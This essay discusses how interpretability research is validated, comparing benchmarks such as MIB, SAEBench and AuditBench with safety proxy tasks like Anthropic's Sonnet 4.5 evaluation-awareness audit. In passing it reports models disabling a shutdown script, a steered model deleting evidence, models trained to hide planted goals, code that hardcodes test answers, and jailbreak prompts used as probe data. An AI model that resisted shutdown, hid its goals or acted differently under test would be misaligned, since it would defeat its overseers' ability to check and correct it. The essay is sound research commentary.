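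Interpretability research was also narrow before the leaderboards. Three months before MIB's release, Sharkey and colleagues complained, like Casper, that researchers chose convenient tasks, and added that attempts to find circuits for arbitrary tasks had gone less well. They listed GPT-2 and the modular addition network among the models the field usually studies, and warned that too much attention to toy models and selected subtasks could encourage methods that don't carry over to realistic settings.

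MIB's organisers added less-studied tasks and larger models partly for this reason. This has had limited success so far, since two of the three circuit teams in 2025 used only the two smallest models.

The benchmarks' creators do not ask for every project to be ranked. Mueller and colleagues present MIB's goal as a key goal but not the only one, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge gaps in SAEBench. Sharkey and colleagues call benchmarking a proven way to make incremental improvements in other areas of machine learning, but they list it alongside several other ways to validate research. These include predicting unusual failures and building replacement parts, as Cammarata and colleagues did.

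Nanda's team suspects that the field does too much exploratory work relative to its value, because many researchers find curiosity-driven science the most appealing. Like Olah and Jermyn, they base this judgement on their experience of the field. They still accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they want some of the field to pursue it.

None of this evidence shows that leaderboards have displaced exploratory work. Someone could test that claim by counting how many interpretability papers from before and after 2025 report a score on a shared suite as their main result, and how many report a new phenomenon. They would learn most by separating academic researchers from those at AI companies and checking whether reviewers treated the two kinds of result differently.

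## Why judge interpretability by concrete safety problems instead?

Researchers who explore without a benchmark still have to convince other people that their findings are true and worth knowing. Marks proposes downstream tasks as a way to do this, because he worries that an insight from interpretability research may be illusory, or real but unimportant.

Marks gives saliency maps as an example of an illusory insight. On a photograph of a bird, such a map might highlight the outline, eye and beak, suggesting that the classifier uses these features. But the same technique produces equally convincing maps for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about birds. Researchers now know to compare against random networks, but Marks points out that they mostly devise such checks after a method has misled them. New kinds of claims therefore tend to be made before anyone knows how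 to test them.

Marks's example of an unimportant finding is an imagined numerical error in GPT-2 that makes the vector for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times as long as it should be. The finding would be true, but nobody could do anything with it. Real cases are harder to judge. Some neuroscientists have long hoped for a truth serum, and Marks assumes that their discoveries have brought one somewhat closer, but as far as he knows, nothing based on neuroscience works better than alcohol. It is hard to tell whether they need only a few more insights or are still far from making one.

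Testing insights on a downstream task helps researchers detect those that are illusory or trivial. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, and an insight that lets a researcher outperform every other approach is less likely to be trivial. Marks also trusts this kind of success more than elegance, since plenty of elegant mathematics has never been useful.

How demanding the test is depends on what the competing methods may use. Marks describes three settings:

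- In a fair fight, the competitors work under the same restrictions as the interpretability method, with the same data and the same access to the model. The task can be artificial.
- In a no-holds-barred contest, they can do anything that might work, including collecting new data.
- In the wild, the problem is one that people actually face.

Marks asks only that methods be compared fairly with alternatives, and he thinks such comparisons provide most of the validation. For example, a method that uses data about honesty to make a model more honest has to beat fine-tuning on that data, prompting with examples from it, and simply instructing the model to be honest.

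### SHIFT and the deleted words

Marks gives an example from his work on classifying short biographies by profession. Suppose that in the training data every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier could learn to recognise gender instead of profession, and checking it against the labels would not reveal the mistake. The usual remedies need some examples that separate the two, such as biographies of male nurses. Marks and his colleagues tried to fix the classifier without such examples.

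In their method, SHIFT, a person looks through the model's internal features that matter to the classifier and picks out those that seem to be about gender. The researchers then switch these off and train the classifier on what remains. They compared SHIFT with a concept bottleneck, the only other reasonable method they could think of that worked under the same restrictions. A concept bottleneck forces a model to make its predictions through concepts that people have defined.

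Marks later learned of a much simpler method. Deleting gendered words such as "she" and "his" from the biographies and then training an ordinary classifier gives results competitive with SHIFT.

It would be easy to dismiss this baseline, since deleting words can't help when the unwanted cue isn't tied to particular words. But Marks concedes that SHIFT might not work in such cases either. He worries that it is only "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails. (SAEBench includes a version of the same task, as one of the two metrics that Chanin advises against using.)

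Marks still thinks interpretability suits this kind of problem. A model might report what it believes or what it expects people to believe. If the two match throughout the training data, labels can't distinguish them, but someone who can see which features the model uses might be able to. He attributes most of interpretability's value to cases like this, where the data can't isolate what people want to control, and only about 35% to discovering problems nobody anticipated.

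The result from deleting words weakens the case for SHIFT but supports Marks's way of testing the method. Because this was a downstream task, anyone could propose a rival method without knowing how SHIFT works. A score for how well the chosen features represent gender would not have exposed the problem. The result also shows that a win on a downstream task is provisional, because someone may later think of a better baseline.

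### Google DeepMind tests its own tool

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind came to a similar view through its work on SAEs. The designs it found in 2024 reconstructed activations more accurately, but the team struggled to work out what this achieved. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a slightly smaller error would let people do.

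The team therefore asked whether SAEs could already do anything that was hard to do without them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described their main test, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot. They compared probes that could use only a few SAE features with a baseline linear probe that used the whole activation vector.

They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses thousands of numbers, so it can fit accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to do so.

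To make the task difficult, Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks to the harmful prompts. A jailbreak is text intended to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. They counted these prompts as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a dangerous request.

The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on 1,014 more of the same kind. The main test used a further 3,850 prompts from other collections, including two jailbreaks absent from the training data and new harmless instructions, such as repeating a text in capitals. All the activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

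The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and the familiar test prompts, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature couldn't even separate the training prompts properly. With about 20 features, the SAE probes handled familiar prompts well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

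To narrow down the cause, the researchers first gave the SAEs extra training on chat conversations, in case they lacked the right features. This closed only about half of the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the original. This lowered performance by around 0.001 on training prompts, but on unfamiliar prompts it lowered performance by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. The SAEs were therefore losing information that mattered much more for unfamiliar prompts than for training prompts.

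SAEs did help the researchers notice a flaw in an early version of the data. One of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes, so the linear probe also benefited from what the SAE had revealed. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs can detect such flaws about as well.

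### What a failed task can show

The reason the SAE probes lost is less clear. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly on this test. Or their SAEs may never have learned the right features. A third possibility is that SAEs represent accidental patterns as readily as meaningful ones, so limiting a probe to a few features does not particularly favor the meaningful ones.

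Marks similarly objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. He would prefer a test in which a person inspects the features and excludes the irrelevant ones, as in SHIFT. Smith and colleagues write that they are now much less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. A downstream task can thus show that a tool didn't help without showing what is wrong with it, and a low leaderboard score has the same limitation.

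In deciding to change course, the team also considered the AxBench results on steering, negative results on making models forget information, and the broader study of probes by Kantamneni and colleagues. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that study, describes a recurring pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, tried hard to find a strong baseline. The two probing studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, but the studies covered different data and reached similar conclusions.

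Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. They stopped prioritizing improvements to SAEs and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, though they still recommend SAEs for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. Their conclusion seems reasonable. One failure could reflect a badly chosen task, but several are harder to explain that way when the researchers picked some of the tasks because they thought SAEs would have an advantage.

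### From ultimate goal to proxy task

In December 2025 the team turned this experience into general advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team's ultimate goal is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, to go well. This is too vague to guide a research project, so the team first chooses what it calls a North Star, a smaller goal that would help achieve the ultimate one. One example is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them.

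The next step is to find a proxy task, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress toward the North Star. Better SAE reconstruction fails this test because the team can't identify a North Star that it would help them reach.

Proxy tasks closely resemble Marks's downstream tasks, as Nanda's team acknowledges. But Marks thinks success on a downstream task is evidence that an insight is both real and important, whereas Nanda's team thinks it mainly shows that the insight is real. Someone could solve the biography problem perfectly and still learn nothing that matters for AI safety. The North Star is meant to connect the proxy task to safety.

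The team also warns against treating a proxy task as a leaderboard: "This is not some benchmark to blindly optimise." One difference is that researchers can change a proxy task, whereas the organisers of a leaderboard can't easily replace its test, because old and new scores would no longer be comparable. For example, a lie detector that worked only when a model wrote "I should lie now" before lying could get a perfect score on a benchmark made of such cases and miss every other lie. Nanda's team expects researchers to look for such failures and to change the task when it stops tracking the goal.

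It also matters how researchers obtained a result. In a project supervised by Nanda's team, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models make things up. They found features that seemed to track whether the model had information about the person or thing in question. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" in reply to an easy question. The effect alone would not have been impressive, because many crude methods can disrupt a model's refusals. Nanda's team found it interesting because the search for the features made no reference to refusals. A leaderboard that measured only the effect would have scored a crude method just as highly.

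### Simple methods and short deadlines

The team advises researchers to begin with the easiest method that might work, whether or not it involves a model's internals. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and received a message that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation.

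The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that the shutdown came first, and the model then complied every time. They stopped there, without using any interpretability tools. (Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally after the same clarification.)

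Nanda's team recommends a time limit for exploratory projects, ideally about two weeks. When it runs out, the researchers should look for a proxy task that tests what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they can set one more deadline but should then move on.

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, one of InterpBench's creators, worked in roughly this order. They wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length before answering. They compared such a model with the base model it came from and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. The base model was also fairly good at reconsidering when it continued from "Wait", so the training may have mostly taught the model when to reconsider.

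To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when the base model should go back and reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The researchers designed this proxy task around a hypothesis they already had, whereas researchers using MIB start with the task.

The advice also discourages using many of the models that leaderboards rely on. Nanda's team does not recommend starting with very small models such as GPT-2 small, because a finding may reflect quirks that larger models don't share. The team would still support a project on one of these models if the researchers had an especially convincing North Star and proxy task.

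Some of this advice depends on when the team thinks AGI might arrive. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five. Someone who expects AGI much later has less reason to hurry. The team has also become more pessimistic about fully explaining models. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision for the field probably dead. Nanda's team doesn't want others to abandon that vision altogether, but it asks them, too, to show progress through tasks rather than through smaller reconstruction errors.

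### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

The leading example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is work that Jack Lindsey's team did at Anthropic before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests (evaluation awareness). The paper reports that the rate rose to about 8% after Lindsey's team suppressed this awareness inside the model.

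Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the experiment in more detail. The main test consisted of 100 scenarios in which the model could benefit from behaving badly. In one, an AI assistant at a company has been passing confidential techniques to students, and a coming inspection may expose it. Scheduled maintenance gives it a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 refused to misbehave in every scenario, but in over 80% of them it said it seemed to be facing a test.

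To suppress this awareness, the researchers needed directions in the model's activations that represented it. One way of finding them used a pair of sentences:

v = h("The following is a fictional scenario.") − h("The following is a real scenario.")

Here h is the model's activation vector at the end of each sentence, so v should capture the difference between fiction and reality. The researchers then subtracted a multiple of v from the activations at every position in the text. They tried four such vectors and ten SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream".

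All 14 vectors made the model less likely to mention that it was in a test. The vectors with the largest effect on behaviour made it misbehave in 8–9% of the scenarios, but with most of the others the rate was 1–5% or still zero. In the confidential techniques case, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features with equal strength, and the model never misbehaved. This makes it less likely that any sufficiently strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

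The 8% figure is therefore accurate, but it comes from the most effective vectors on the one test out of three where they worked best.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, before steering | Misaligned, before steering | Misaligned, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for self-interested misconduct | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
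| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Sabotage increased by only one or a few cases out of 50. Without any steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios in the first test and over 40% in the second. So even with its awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did better than its predecessor.

These comparisons support a milder conclusion than Nanda's team draws. The team writes that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, and that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic concludes that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, and that it also improved in other ways during training. Anthropic adds that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the result, since noticing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

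Anthropic also checked whether the same features matter when nobody is steering the model. It collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four awareness-related features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. This suggests that awareness has some effect on the model's ordinary behaviour, though these features explain only a small share of it.

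### What the case adds to the argument

Nanda's team sees the case as evidence of how well simple methods can work. It reports that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, despite all the effort the field had put into SAEs. SAEs look slightly more useful in the system card. In a separate set of 50 simulated conversations, two interventions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour: suppressing the SAE feature "Fake or suspicious content" and using the pair of sentences about fictional and real scenarios. SAEs also helped the researchers identify which concepts became more active during training.

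The stronger lesson is that looking inside the model is useful, because testers who could see only its behaviour had no good way to tell whether it was aligned or had merely noticed the test. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic didn't publish full results from its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. According to the system card, as quoted by Willison, the model had often recognised these scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to be representative.

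More realistic tests would also help, but they are hard to produce. One reason, Nanda's team notes, is that a model can recognise text written by another language model, which rules out most easy ways of creating them. The team can't think of a method it expects to work better than steering. By Marks's standards, Anthropic's steering work comes close to a demonstration in the wild, because the problem arose in a real model that a company was about to release. It isn't a full contest, because Anthropic compared its vectors with one another and with random ones, but not with a completely different approach.

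The audit would also have made a poor leaderboard. If researchers had competed to find the vector that revealed the most misbehaviour, the easiest way to win would have been to find one that causes misbehaviour whatever the model thinks about being tested. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its own vectors did this, but can't rule it out. Nanda's team says that researchers should try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested as effectively as possible, but must not optimise the rate of misalignment that results. Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, not by trying to raise that rate.

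However, the audit is only loosely connected to mechanistic interpretability. Nanda's team doesn't classify it as mechanistic interpretability, because the researchers used the vectors mainly to control the model rather than explain it. Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism behind the effect and suggests that circuit-finding methods might help, so the kind of research that MIB tries to measure could still be useful.

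### Later audits

Anthropic recommended in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that examining a model's internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. For a later system card, it again suppressed the model's representations of evaluation awareness. It also monitored the model's features while investigating isolated cases of deception by omission, such as leaving out concerning information about Anthropic.

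The practice continued in 2026. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists analyses of the model's internals among the alignment tests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that tests and real use appear largely distinguishable in its internal representations. So far, this awareness has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

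Interpretability has become a regular part of at least one company's safety work. But in all of these audits the company examined its own models, with access that few outsiders have. These cases show that the methods can inform an audit, but they provide less evidence about how often the findings changed a decision.

### Actionability as a standard

In their 2026 position paper, Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead people to do something outside the field that they would not otherwise have done. They rate such work on concreteness, which is how precisely the researchers say what someone should do, and validation, which is how well the researchers have shown that doing it helps. They cite Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 as an example that rates highly on both.

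Their standard covers more than safety. A doctor who learns when to distrust an AI diagnosis has gained something from interpretability, and so has a developer who builds a more accurate model. They therefore propose different tests for different people:

| Who acts | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Removing an unwanted behaviour | Whether the method beats prompting and fine-tuning, works in other settings, and leaves unrelated abilities intact |
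| Users, including experts such as doctors | Trusting or overriding an answer | Whether people understand the explanation and do their own task better with it, and whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly |
| Regulators and safety teams | Auditing a model | Whether the method makes oversight cheaper or more feasible |

Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". This criticism applies to MIB but not to AxBench, which also tests prompting and fine-tuning. But their criteria for methods that change a model include faithfulness, which MIB measures, so a circuit may need to pass a test like MIB's as well as have a practical use.

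They blame the shortage of practical results partly on incentives. Conferences accept papers for new methods without requiring an application, and reviewers may dismiss applied work as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

The main opposing view that Orgad and colleagues discuss comes from David Bau, an interpretability researcher who defends curiosity-driven work. He argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. They reply that they don't disagree. They want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible, and they accept that some projects will have no immediate use.

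Some of their own examples fit Bau's argument well. Research on induction heads, attention heads that help a model pick up patterns from its prompt, later influenced the design of the Mamba architecture. They also rate Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task low on both scales, although they credit it with laying the groundwork for later circuit research. Over several years, researchers can count how many of a field's discoveries turned out to be useful, but a conference reviewer has to decide on one paper within weeks, usually before anyone could know whether it will be useful.

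## Do concrete safety problems avoid the faults of leaderboards?

Uncovering a model's hidden goal is closer to what people want from interpretability than finding a circuit is. But as long as researchers practise on today's models, the task is still a stand-in, and a method can do well on it for the wrong reasons. Most objections to leaderboards can therefore apply to concrete safety problems too.

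### A lie detector that only catches confessions

Nanda's team accepts that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now". Researchers could choose such a detector by accident. They need known lies to practise on, and lies are easiest to confirm when the model has admitted them in writing. If researchers try many detectors and keep the one with the highest score, it may respond only to the admission, which a strategically deceptive model could leave out.

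The team's remedy is to look for such failures and change the task. This depends heavily on the researchers' honesty and imagination, because no organiser holds a private test set. The team also lets people on exploratory projects choose a proxy task after they have found something, which makes it easy to unintentionally pick a test that the finding will pass. MIB's entrants can't do this, because the organisers choose the tasks.

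Better examples of lying are hard to find. The team suggests cases that arise naturally, such as a model answering questions about tests it has faked, but someone first has to establish that the model was lying and not just mistaken. Marks wants a detector that also works when nobody can check the statement independently, for example when a model describes its own private knowledge. Researchers have no known correct answers to score a detector against in those cases, just as they have none for circuits.

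### The auditing game

One way to get an answer key is to plant the thing that researchers have to find. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025. They taught a language model about fictional biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Each bias supposedly led reward models to give high scores to a kind of answer that users don't want. The language model then began to produce such answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes and naming Python variables in a style that Python programmers avoid. Marks and colleagues also trained it never to reveal that it had learned about the biases. Teams of researchers who hadn't been told what was planted then had to find it.

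*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The teams had to do more than list quirks, since the chocolate and the variable names could be unrelated habits. Marks says interpretability tools can show that the quirks are connected. When the model displays a quirk, it internally represents the idea of reward model biases, and this representation influences what it writes.

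However, the teams didn't have to find the connection that way. Nanda's team points out that the auditors received a training dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". The team doubts that this would work on a real model with a goal nobody had planted. Marks also says that he and his colleagues did not show that interpretability was the most effective way to win, and that some techniques using only the model's outputs worked well. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when speaking as the assistant.

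Nanda's team still thinks the game taught people a lot about finding hidden goals. But three wins out of four are better evidence that people can audit a model with this kind of help than that examining its internals led to the wins.

### What else is in the vector?

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no known correct answer to check its findings against. When Anthropic subtracted vectors meant to represent the model's awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved more often. The natural reading is that it would also misbehave in real use, but Nanda's team suggests in a footnote that Sonnet might never have done so. The vectors might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting them could have caused the bad behaviour directly.

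The team doesn't think this happened. But Anthropic's control with random features can't rule it out, because a random feature probably has nothing to do with misalignment.

Lindsey's team found that several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. Those vectors may have left the model's awareness of being tested intact, or the vectors that did change its behaviour may have worked through something other than awareness. To test the second explanation, researchers could apply the vectors that changed behaviour in situations where the model already believes it is in real use. If awareness explains the effect, misbehaviour should hardly increase. But they would need an independent way to tell what the model believes, which is the difficulty that led Anthropic to use steering.

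In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built a steering vector from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, expecting it to make models reveal what they were hiding. Models steered with it often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. As with the powerful featurizers on MIB, the intervention had the intended kind of effect, but that effect reflected the tool rather than the model.

### Problems that suit the tool

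A proxy task can also be a poor choice if interpretability has little chance of helping with it. Marks raised this objection to the main SAE experiment by Smith and colleagues, which compared ways of detecting harmful prompts. He saw no strong reason to expect interpretability to help there, and thought the failure was stronger evidence about the limits of interpretability in that setting than about SAEs. Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a tool presented as practical should be useful for it. He would have been happy if SAEs had come close to the linear probe, but the large gap suggested that they had not found the right concepts. He agreed that the team could choose better tasks and asked for suggestions.

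Marks then set out principles for choosing problems. Ordinary machine learning is very good at using examples or grades of a behaviour to train a model to behave as desired. Interpretability is therefore unlikely to beat standard methods on problems that people can easily provoke and recognise in the model's output. Marks puts flattery, jailbreaks and steering a model with example texts in this category. By his reasoning, the low scores of steering methods on AxBench are unsurprising.

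He expects interpretability to be more useful when something blocks the standard approach. This can happen when people can't judge a model's behaviour. For example, a model that writes code might cheat in ways too subtle for reviewers to notice, even though it represents the cheating internally. It can also happen when people can't collect the right data. If every chest X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another, a classifier may learn to tell the hospitals apart, and fixing the data could mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

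The Sonnet audit fits this second pattern. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it has an opportunity and believes the situation is real. Testers can easily write a scenario that offers the opportunity, but they may be unable to write one that the model believes is real. Steering might supply the missing belief. This makes the audit a better choice of problem than detecting harmful prompts, where ordinary training data were available.

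Marks admits that starting from a set of tools and looking for problems to suit them is an odd way to work. Casper criticised a similar practice when he complained that researchers pick problems their tools happen to solve. Marks, however, insists on comparing the tools with strong competing methods, which may still perform better, and he advises people outside research to try collecting better data first. If researchers chose all their tasks by these principles, they would learn where interpretability can outperform other methods, but not how often such problems come up.

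### From separate games to a shared suite

Results are hard to combine when each team picks its own problem. In Marks's game, some techniques that used only the model's outputs worked well. In another game from 2025, auditors had to spot models that were deliberately underperforming, but access to outputs was not enough. The games differed in the secret, how the organisers planted it, the auditors and the tools, so nobody can tell which of these explains the different results. The same people can't replay a game with another tool either, because they already know the answer.

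Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to make such comparisons possible. They trained copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that display it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many copies revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder method trains the model to imitate answers that conceal the behaviour. The harsher one, called KTO, also penalises answers that reveal it. These combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

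The auditor is an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and most set-ups add one tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 set-ups, with 16 runs on each of the 56 models.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
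| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. None of the three best tools looks inside the model being audited. The five tools that do, which include SAEs and steering, raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions. They made little difference on models that learned from conversations and had the same milder training. On KTO models, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat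 alone.

SAEs had one clear success. Some models express scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The features pointed it towards regulation and criticism of government. However, two of the tools that used a helper model each found the behaviour in 15 runs.

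### Useful evidence and useless tools

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could bring up relevant evidence without helping the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent ignored the tool, and in two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper, the agent never used it.

Sometimes the tool distracted the agent. With Petri's transcripts, the agent noticed in 41 of 64 runs that a model deferred to users who were wrong, up from 17 without them. But it noticed a model's strong views on animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri.

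The agent could also fail to draw the right conclusion from the right evidence. One model writes code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

This is a problem for any benchmark that scores a tool by its raw output, because a featurizer could isolate a concept perfectly and still not help an investigator learn anything. The size of the gap probably depends on the agent, though, and Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may narrow the gap.

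### The dispute comes back

AuditBench avoids two of MIB's main weaknesses. Answers can be checked, because the researchers know what they planted in the models, and cruder methods can outperform interpretability. It has no public ranking, but the models, the agent and the code are available, so anyone could start one.

If someone did, many of the old arguments would apply again. The ranking depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Raw text completion with a helper succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, which makes sense because continuing a text resembles how those models were trained. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model with a goal of its own. Sheshadri and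 colleagues warn that a benchmark built on one kind of training could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

All 56 models may also be too easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a bad tendency that developed gradually might be spread more widely. An agent also gets no credit for finding a real problem in Llama that nobody planted, much as MIB gives no credit for a variable that its organisers didn't think of.

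Tuning may also have inflated the results, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the results they report. The model on which SAEs did so well is one of them. All 12 had the milder training against confessions, as did the only group in which tools that look inside the model clearly helped. Tuning can't fully explain why the tools helped there, because half of the 12 had learned from conversations, and the same tools made little difference on models trained that way. Separate results for the other 44 models would help show how much tuning mattered.

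Even a fair ranking of tools might become outdated as models change. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* expects that writing the start of a model's answer will work less well as models become more capable and learn to recognise the trick. The commenter suggests testing which tools still work on models trained to expect it. If the best tools on AuditBench depend on models not recognising such tricks, tools that examine a model's internals could become more valuable even though they score poorly now.

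Like any other benchmark, a shared suite of safety problems can suffer from tuning, narrow coverage and doubtful validity. But the disagreements it raises are more useful, because it matters to anyone who has to audit a model whether a planted behaviour resembles a real one, while few people outside interpretability need to know how to weight circuits of different sizes.

### Newton and the ten-year plan

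Some critics object to any target that researchers set in advance, whether a safety problem or a place on a leaderboard. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues that planning for impact steers people away from important science. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, or considering only plans that would have an impact within ten years.

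Ngo wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know beforehand that a safety method will work. He thinks ambitious interpretability aimed at this. Pragmatic interpretability aims at practical fixes instead, and he fears it may drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and the heads of AI companies. For example, work on stopping models from acting differently when tested could be part of a fix or end up mainly as a demonstration.

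Nanda's team anticipated part of this objection, and its members disagree about how much basic science to do. But the team says that telling which ideas deserve persistence is harder than persisting. A researcher can use the two-week limit to check progress, then carry on or try a new approach to the same problem. The team also grants that Lindsey's group has good reasons to explore more freely, since it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, but doubts that many readers have the same advantages.

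Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with reaching many of its conclusions years earlier, answered Ngo more directly. He thinks the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could determine whether a catastrophe happens. Ngo claims that incremental work is as likely to do harm as good unless it follows some deeper principle, so relying on it means relying on luck. He clarified that he doesn't think everyone will die unless somebody first understands intelligence. Shah expects incremental work to reduce risk substantially overall.

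Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's view, because they are famous for succeeding and their example doesn't tell us how many equally curious people found nothing. Still, a rule requiring a foreseeable payoff would have excluded some of the most valuable science ever done, and a team that follows such a rule won't find out what it missed.

### Harder tests instead of higher scores

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely, the goal that Nanda's team gave up. He compares this to finding a bug with a proper debugger instead of guessing from printed messages. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working, while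 a fix that nobody understands may fail without warning.

Unlike Ngo, Gao wants clear measures of progress, and he proposes two. The first tests features:

1. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active.
2. They use the explanation alone to predict the feature's activity on new text.
3. They put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones.
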